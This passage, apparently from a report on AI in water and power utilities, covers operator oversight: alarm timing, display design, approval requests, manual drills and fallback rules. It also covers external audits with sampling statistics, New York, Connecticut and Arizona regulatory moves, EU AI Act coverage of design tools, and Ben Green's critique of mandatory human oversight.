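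| Arrangement | Alarm | Time to understand | Time to act | Pump starts | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 6.45 | 20 min | 25 min | 7.30 | 15 min too late |
| Operator who often runs the pumps by hand | 6.45 | 5 min | 25 min | 7.15 | None |
| Remote start that bypasses the AI | 6.45 | 20 min | 5 min | 7.10 | 5 min |
| Alarm at 2.5 metres | 6.15 | 20 min | 25 min | 7.00 | 15 min |
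| Practised operator and remote start | 6.45 | 5 min | 5 min | 6.55 | 20 min |

Even the best-trained operator still has to wait for the technician, so practice alone does not solve the problem. The remote start without practice is barely enough at usual demand. If demand is a quarter higher, only 24 minutes remain after the alarm, and the pump starts a minute too late.

The earlier alarm is easy to set up, but the tank may pass 2.5 metres on many ordinary evenings, and the operators would then learn to ignore the alarm. A better alarm would sound when the level sensor and pressure gauge readings differ by more than 0.3 metres. It would sound at 6.09 on this evening and stay silent on most others.

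Operators have less time with a power line. Suppose a line carrying 70 per cent of its rated current jumps to 120 per cent when a neighbouring line trips. Heating grows with the square of the current. If the line's temperature closes 63 per cent of the remaining gap to its final value every 12 minutes, it reaches its limit after 12 × ln((1.2² − 0.7²) / (1.2² − 1)) minutes, or about nine. An operator who can relieve the line in one minute by opening a breaker elsewhere has eight minutes to decide. If the only remedy is a power station that takes 15 minutes to raise its output, the operator would have had to decide six minutes before the neighbouring line tripped. In that case, operators have to use what they know to change the plan before a fault occurs.

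Some failures happen too fast for even well-trained operators to respond. The South Australian wind farms, for example, cut their output within seconds. Bainbridge argues that the response to such failures has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) also accept fully automatic control where people are physically too slow, provided that the system has safety limits and a fallback. Operators then need to understand those limits and keep the grid in a state that the automatic protection can handle.

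Designers can also give operators more time to act before harm occurs. In *Organising AI for safety*, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) studied proposals for AI in microgrids, small local grids that can disconnect from the main one. Power grids are a standard example of tightly coupled systems, in which one event follows another with little opportunity to intervene. Gazos and colleagues suggest that AI may loosen this coupling because it can adapt to changing conditions, but it also makes the system's interactions more complex. A larger tank gives operators extra time without adding this complexity.

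### What the screen should show

For each pump, the screen should show the plan, the reason for it, the assumption it depends on and the expected level. The entry at 6 pm might read "off until 6.30, when electricity gets cheaper; assumes demand below 220 cubic metres an hour; expected level at 6.30, 2 metres". An operator who sees the level still at 3 metres at 6.15 then has reason to suspect a problem half an hour before the alarm.

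The screen should also show how hard the system is working. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a main starts to leak, the AI may hold the pressure steady by running the pumps longer, and a display of pressure alone will look normal until the pumps reach their limit. Showing pump hours next to the expected figure would reveal the leak sooner. At least one important reading should reach the control room without passing through the AI, as the pressure gauge does in the tank example.

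Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when the automation controlled individual components. They did not find the same benefit in an experiment with automation that took over the steps of a procedure. An AI that carries out a whole pumping plan is more like the second kind, so a utility should test its operator display in a drill before relying on it.

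### When the AI has to ask

Sharma and Pursiainen recommend that, during steady operation, a person supervise the automatic system and be able to interrupt it. For decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after a failure, they recommend that the system need a person's approval before it acts.

For the pumps, the AI would need an operator's approval to leave the range that the design authority has set, to close a valve on a main, or to continue when two instruments disagree. With each request, it should give a deadline and say what will happen if nobody answers. It also has to send the request early enough for the operator to understand it, because a request at 6.49 for a decision by 6.50 satisfies the procedure but gives her no real choice.

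The number of requests has to stay small. If each takes ten minutes' thought, 60 requests would fill ten hours of a 12-hour shift. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. If operators get too many requests, the design authority should widen the approved range for the harmless ones so that operators have time for the rest.

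### How often staff should run the system by hand

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that is impossible. A water utility can usually allow manual control because its tanks give operators time to correct a mistake. Operators need the simulator in a control room where one wrong action could black out a city.

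| Practice | How often | What happens | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pumping station by hand | 30 minutes each shift | The operator predicts the tank level, then runs the pump | The level ends within 0.3 metres of the prediction |
| Whole network without AI | One day each quarter | Simple level switches run the pumps | Every customer keeps the required pressure |
| Fallback drill | Twice a year for each shift, once at night | The AI becomes unavailable or gives a wrong plan in a simulation | The shift makes the system safe before the deadline |
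| Field exercise | Once a year | Technicians travel to the stations and start the pumps | Their times match those in the emergency plan |

Running the system by hand probably costs less than a manager expects. If the AI saves €40,000 a year on electricity and operators run the system by hand for half an hour of each 12-hour shift, the utility loses one twenty-fourth of the saving, or about €1,700 a year. It can lose less by scheduling the drills outside the hours when electricity is expensive. Staff time for the drills will cost more than the lost saving.

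In some drills, the AI should keep working but be wrong, as with the stuck sensor. If someone announces that the AI is off, operators don't practise the difficult part, which is realising that it should be off. The drills should also vary. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. A simple simulator is enough for learning how the process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one.

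Bainbridge observes that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Cutting the training budget after each trouble-free year therefore takes training away from the operators who may need it most.

### What to log and when to switch back

The log should record each recommendation, the data behind it, whether the operator accepted it, how long she took, and her reason if she changed it. It should also record every period of manual running and the result of every drill. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI in critical infrastructure partly by the time between detecting a problem and containing it. A utility can measure this time in its drills and compare it with how long the problem would take to cause harm.

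Staff need to agree in advance on numerical thresholds for switching back, since few people want to be the one who turns off an expensive system on a hunch. The utility might stop using the AI's schedule if demand differs from the forecast by more than 15 per cent for two hours, if the tank's instruments give readings more than 0.3 metres apart, or if nobody on the shift has passed a fallback drill in the past six months.

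The pumps should return to level switches first and to manual control only if those fail as well. Otherwise the operator has to take over the whole job when the process is least stable. In the tank example, the level switch must not use the sensor that has stuck. The AI should also not take over again until someone has found the cause, because a system that switches back and forth several times a night is harder to follow than either method alone.

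### Warning signs

Overrides may fall because the AI has improved, because engineers have added a missing constraint, or because operators are checking less carefully. Suppose operators used to change 3 per cent of recommendations, and last month they accepted all 200. If the recommendations were no better and operators were checking as carefully as before, the chance of this would be about one in 440. A manager can find out whether operators are still checking carefully by giving the shift a few faulty plans in a simulation. Planting faults in the live system is a bad idea, and Bainbridge warns that operators who meet artificial failures will stop trusting the automation.

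Approval times are useful if the manager compares them with the work involved. An operator can't read the reason for a request and check two gauges in four seconds. Quick approval of a routine start may be harmless, but if unusual requests take no longer than routine ones, the operators probably aren't reading them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means. An operator with 60 requests to clear and a manager who complains about delays is in that position, and telling her to be more careful won't help.

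A failed drill should lead to the same steps as a failed staff test. The details of the failure matter more than the score. If the shift understood the fault in five minutes but the technician arrived too late, the utility needs a remote start. If the shift spent 20 minutes trusting the stuck sensor, the operators need practice and a better display. Managers should also look for drills that succeed only because the same experienced operator always steps in, and drills that the utility keeps postponing because everyone is busy.

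Some operators keep turning the automation off. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connects this with the value people place on their skill, including the confidence that they can take over when they have to. Scheduled time at the controls would give them a legitimate way to keep that skill and confidence.

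## Auditing from outside and what the law requires

A water utility that runs its own drills and checks its own records has reasons to go easy on itself. It has to retrain any shift that fails, and a long list of wrong settings embarrasses the manager who bought the AI tool. Customers can't see any of this, so someone from outside the utility has to do part of the checking.

### What an auditor can examine

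The inventory is the quickest thing to examine. It lists the AI tools a utility uses and what each one does, and the joint guidance from the cyber security agencies also recommends keeping one. An inventory helps a regulator decide where to ask questions, but it doesn't show whether the tools work well. It can also be incomplete, and an auditor can't tell that by reading it, so she has to work backwards from the plant. She picks 20 relays, pumps and recent drawings, asks who or what chose their settings and sizes, and checks that any AI tools involved are on the list. A tool that an outside consultant used is probably the easiest to miss.

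The documents show what the designers considered. An auditor reading the record of the two-loop network would see within minutes that the program ran only with all pipes open. But documents can agree with one another and still be wrong. The computer models of South Australia's wind farms did not show the grid operator the counter that later shut down the turbines.

Comparing the plant with its documents can catch that kind of error if the auditor reads everything stored in the controller, not only the values the documents mention. It also catches unrecorded repairs. It can't show that a setting or size was sensible, because a 1-inch pipe in the ground matches the record even if 1 inch is the wrong size.

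The auditor can also question staff, using a test or a full comprehension audit. Their answers are the most direct evidence that someone can predict what the system will do. But they cover only the people she meets that day, and an operator who has memorized the record will repeat its mistakes.

Regulators have begun with a utility's inventory and documents, which are easier to audit because the utility can email them. Checking the plant and questioning the staff require a visit from someone who knows about relays or pumps.

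### What American regulators ask for

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file a written inventory of every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Utilities must also disclose their AI policies, procedures and protocols, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that utilities must file twice a year, and that officials will look at the types of AI in use, such as machine learning or generative AI. The commission will use the filings to decide what further rules it needs.

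Utilities have 60 days to file the first reports, so the deadline is about November 16, 2026. No filings were publicly known by mid-October.

The order defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. A program that chooses pipe diameters to minimise cost fits that description. The regulators also mention GridCARE, a system the utility National Grid uses to free up grid capacity for large new customers, a task closer to planning than to daily control. But the inventory covers AI in a utility's "operations", so a company might leave out a tool that a consultant used once, five years ago. The first filings should show how utilities interpret that word.

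As reported, the order doesn't require anyone to inspect a relay or question an operator. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, for finding equipment problems early, and for inspections and mapping. Even a complete list of such uses would not show whether the staff can tell when a tool is wrong. The six months between filings is also a long time for a tool that keeps changing its settings. If it revises a random 2 per cent of them each week, about 41 per cent will have changed at least once by the next filing.

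Connecticut may follow. In October 2026 its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator to review AI use in electric, gas and water systems. Keller (2026) reports in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that they cited statements by the energy companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI. They urged the regulator to make utilities report the full scope of their AI systems, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*.

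WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* adds that the report would describe each system, including its level of human oversight, the protocols for using it and any outside vendors. Information about oversight is closer to what operators need than a plain inventory. But a utility could report that an operator approves every action without showing that the operator understands any of them. The regulator still has to decide whether to act on the petition.

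Arizona took a softer approach in March 2026, when a commissioner opened an inquiry that asks, but does not order, electric and gas companies and the larger water companies to explain how they use AI (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026). The request explicitly includes planning and forecasting, so it comes closer to covering design than New York's does. A workshop on the answers will take place before the end of the year.

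### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further than an inventory and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, most of which it lists in Annex III. Point 2 covers AI intended for use as "safety components in the management and operation" of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the AI system, and the deployer, here the utility that uses it.

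| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. It covers the main design choices, the assumptions behind them and what the system optimises for. |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its life. |
| 13 | Provider | Make the output clear enough for the deployer to interpret, and supply instructions that state the system's limits and foreseeable risks. |
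| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice problems, override it and stop it. |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. |

Article 14 also requires the provider to help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

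These articles would give operators much of what they lack, but the documentation under Article 11 describes the AI tool, not the network it designs. A supplier can explain fully how its relay software works without recording why one transformer relay has a multiplier of 0.134. The supplier also writes this documentation mainly for the authorities, while the utility gets the instructions for use. The utility therefore still has to keep its own design record. It should also keep logs for longer than the six-month minimum, because a fault may not show up until a main bursts years later.

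For critical infrastructure, Article 43 of the Act lets providers assess their own systems, without the independent assessment that some other products need. Authorities can demand the documents and investigate afterwards. Article 49 requires providers to register these systems nationally instead of in the EU's main database, so a customer in another country would have trouble looking them up.

Utilities also have more time than the Act originally gave them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Tools already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although the Act sets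 a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use. A company could therefore buy a relay tool in November 2027 and run it for years outside these rules.

### Whether the Act covers an AI that only designs

The program that sized the pipes in the burst-main example finished running before construction began. The wording of point 2 suggests that the Act doesn't treat such a program as high-risk, because the program is neither a component of the network nor part of its management and operation.

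Recital 55, which explains what the legislators meant, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people and that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in data centres, and a pipe-sizing program is nothing like either. It could still be argued that the program qualifies, because the Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people or property, and a bad choice of pipe sizes can do that. Planning could also count as "management". But the program would still have to be a component of something in use.

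| AI tool | High-risk under point 2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watches water pressure and warns of dangerous drops | Yes, in most cases | Recital 55 gives pressure monitoring as an example |
| Revises relay settings every week | Probably | Relays protect people and equipment, and the tool keeps changing how they respond |
| Schedules pumps to save electricity | Unclear | Its purpose is to cut costs, but its failure could leave customers without water |
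| Chose the pipe sizes before construction | Probably not | It plays no part in running the network |

Oddly, this means the same relay settings can come under different rules. If a tool keeps updating them, the supplier probably has to provide logs and a way to stop the tool. If the tool chose them once and an engineer typed them in, the Act probably treats them as ordinary settings.

Some design programs may not count as AI. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission excluded certain systems that only speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and a supplier could argue that this covers a genetic algorithm for pipes. The supplier of a language model that writes its own calculation could not make that argument. A utility that turns a general-purpose model into a safety component can become its provider under Article 25 and take on all of a provider's documentation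 duties.

Article 6 also exempts tools on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment. A supplier might claim this exemption for an AI that prepares data for a grid study. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of what is and isn't high-risk. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, referred to draft guidelines while the Omnibus was still awaiting publication. Final guidelines could settle whether a design tool is high-risk by including one among their examples. Cooley notes that the Omnibus also clarified the Act's scope in places, so a utility's lawyers need to work from the amended text.

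If the Act doesn't cover the pipe-sizing program, ordinary engineering and water-supply rules still apply to the pipes, but they won't necessarily require anyone to tell the operators which scenarios the program left out. Pipes last for decades, so the Act offers operators the least help with the design they have to use longest.

### Ben Green's objection to mandatory oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that duties like those in Article 14 can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this, although the evidence suggests people mostly can't. They tend to rely on an algorithm's poor advice and override its good advice.

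Green's more serious charge is that the requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can buy an algorithm it would otherwise struggle to defend, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

Supporters of oversight can reply that Green's evidence comes largely from decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Often nobody finds out whether a different decision would have been better. An operator who overrides a pump schedule can see within the hour whether the tank fills, and a utility can practise the same emergency until the shift gets it right. A legal duty also gives operators leverage if managers want to cut the drills, because Article 26 requires training and authority for the people overseeing the AI. Removing the duty would not make the AI safer and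 might leave nobody with a clear right to turn it off.

The reply is convincing for the water tank, where a practised operator with a remote start had 20 minutes to spare, but it fails for the wind farms, which cut their output in less than seven seconds, and for a scheme of 40 relays whose behaviour no engineer can predict.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both for public review. A utility could use the results of its fallback drills as that evidence. The AI Act requires oversight to be effective, but Article 14 doesn't require a shift to pass a drill, so a utility and its supplier could comply on paper with an arrangement that Green would reject.

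### An audit of 400 settings

Suppose a town owns a company that supplies water and electricity. An AI tool chose 400 of the company's settings. Of these, 320 are sets of relay values, eight for each of 40 relays, and the other 80 are pump levels and valve pressures. An outside auditor has two weeks to find out whether the settings are right.

The auditor first defines a fault, so that nobody can argue about the definition later. A setting is faulty if the equipment doesn't do what the record describes, or if an assumption in the record no longer holds. After checking that the list of settings is complete, she picks 59 at random and tells the company which ones on the morning of each visit.

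If 5 per cent of the settings were faulty, each check would have a 0.95 chance of finding nothing wrong, and the chance of 59 such checks in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. So if all 59 settings are fine, she can state with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below 5 per cent.

That formula slightly overstates the chance here, because it allows for checking the same setting twice. For 400 settings and no repeats, the chance is 3.8 per cent, and 55 checks would have been enough. Even so, as many as 18 faulty settings could remain. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, she would have to check 211 settings, more than half of them.

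One of the 59 is setting 217, the level at which a pump starts to refill the town's tank. The auditor follows it through three stages.

In the record, the pump starts when the water is 3.1 metres deep. The design authority has approved any level from 2.8 to 3.4 metres, so that operators have time to react if the pump fails. The entry names an engineer who can explain this, and the auditor finds nothing wrong with it.

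The controller at the pumping station also holds the value 3.1, but when the auditor has a technician lower a weighted tape into the tank just as the pump starts, the water is only 2.7 metres deep. A crew replaced the level sensor last winter and mounted the new one 40 centimetres lower without correcting the software. The sensor measures the depth of water above itself, so the screen now shows 40 centimetres too much. The nightly comparison of settings missed the error because the number in the controller never changed, and an audit that checked only that number would have missed it too.

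The auditor then asks the operator on duty how long customers would keep their supply if the pump failed to start. The level drops by 2 metres an hour and the supply fails at half a metre, so the operator answers 78 minutes. That would be correct if the pump were set to start at 3.1 metres, but the real start level is 2.7 metres, which gives customers 66 minutes. The operator understands the system well, but in an emergency she would overestimate the time left by 12 minutes, through no fault of her own.

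With one fault among 59 checks, the auditor can claim only that the fault rate is below about 8 per cent. The cause of the fault is more useful to know than the rate. If the same crew replaced five other sensors that winter, the company should measure all five the same week. The company should then fix any faults it finds and let the auditor draw a new random sample, because rechecking the original 59 would prove little about the other 341.

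She can't ask the shift about every setting, so she picks ten of the 59. If the operators answer all ten correctly, she can conclude only that they would probably get fewer than about 26 per cent of such questions wrong.

### Why a random sample misses a rare fault

Suppose just one of the 400 settings is dangerous. One relay's pickup current for the weak supply after a flood is too high, so the relay would not trip for a fallen wire. A random sample of 59 settings has a 59 in 400 chance of including this one, or about 15 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of including it, the auditor would have to check 380 settings.

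Even if she picks that setting, she may not see the problem, because the technician correctly installed the value in the record. The tool chose the wrong value, so to find the error she has to recalculate how the relay responds to the weak supply, which takes much longer than comparing the installed value with the recorded one.

The auditor can use her time better by choosing some settings according to the damage they could do. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, helps grid companies decide whether they are ready to adopt AI, and sorts possible uses into four levels of consequence, from low to highest. She can rank individual settings in the same way. If 30 of the 400 could injure someone or cut off the whole town, she checks and recalculates all 30, then takes a random 59 from the remaining 370, for 89 checks in total. The 5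 per cent claim applies only to those 370, because she did not pick the 30 at random.

With this method, she is certain to examine the flood setting only if someone has ranked it among the 30. Before 2016, few people would have ranked a counter of voltage dips near the top. Random checks are still necessary because they don't depend on anyone's idea of what is dangerous. She should also ask the operators which settings worry them, and use a few checks on those.

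### Who pays the auditor, and what she may see

An auditor who wants the utility to hire her again has a reason to go easy on it. The regulator could therefore choose the auditor and bill the utility. She should not have sold the utility its AI tool or helped design the network, and she should have no stake in the utility or the tool's vendor. Her report should reach the regulator and the utility's board at the same time, so that managers can't soften it first.

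Complete independence is hard to find in a small field. The person who best understands a make of relay may have worked for its manufacturer. She can still give the auditor technical advice if she declares the connection and someone else draws the conclusions. Changing auditors every few years keeps them from getting too close to the people they audit, but each new auditor has to learn the network. The auditor should also avoid relying on the AI model behind the design tool, since models tend to share errors.

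Suppliers may refuse access on the grounds that their software is a trade secret, but most of the audit doesn't need it. The objective, constraints, scenarios and installed settings all concern the utility's own network, and an engineer can test the design with other programs. The utility should secure the right to show this information to an auditor before it signs the contract, because it will have little bargaining power afterwards.

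Sometimes the auditor does need to see inside the tool, for instance if it behaves differently from its description. She could then examine it at the supplier's offices under a confidentiality agreement. The AI Act has a similar rule for public authorities. They can ask for a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and the documents and tests have proved insufficient. They must then protect any trade secrets.

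Security is a better reason for withholding information from the public. A list of junctions that run dry when one pipe closes would help an operator, but also someone planning an attack. The regulator can see the full report while the public gets a shorter version that gives the types of AI in use, the number of settings checked, the number of faults and the date by which the company must correct them. An attacker could do almost nothing with "one fault in 59 checks", but might be able to use the name of the tank.

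Managers may call a report sensitive when it is merely embarrassing, so the regulator should decide what to remove and record a reason for each deletion. The restrictions must not apply to the people on shift. The warning about junction 7 doesn't help the night operator if the utility keeps it in a secure file she can't open.
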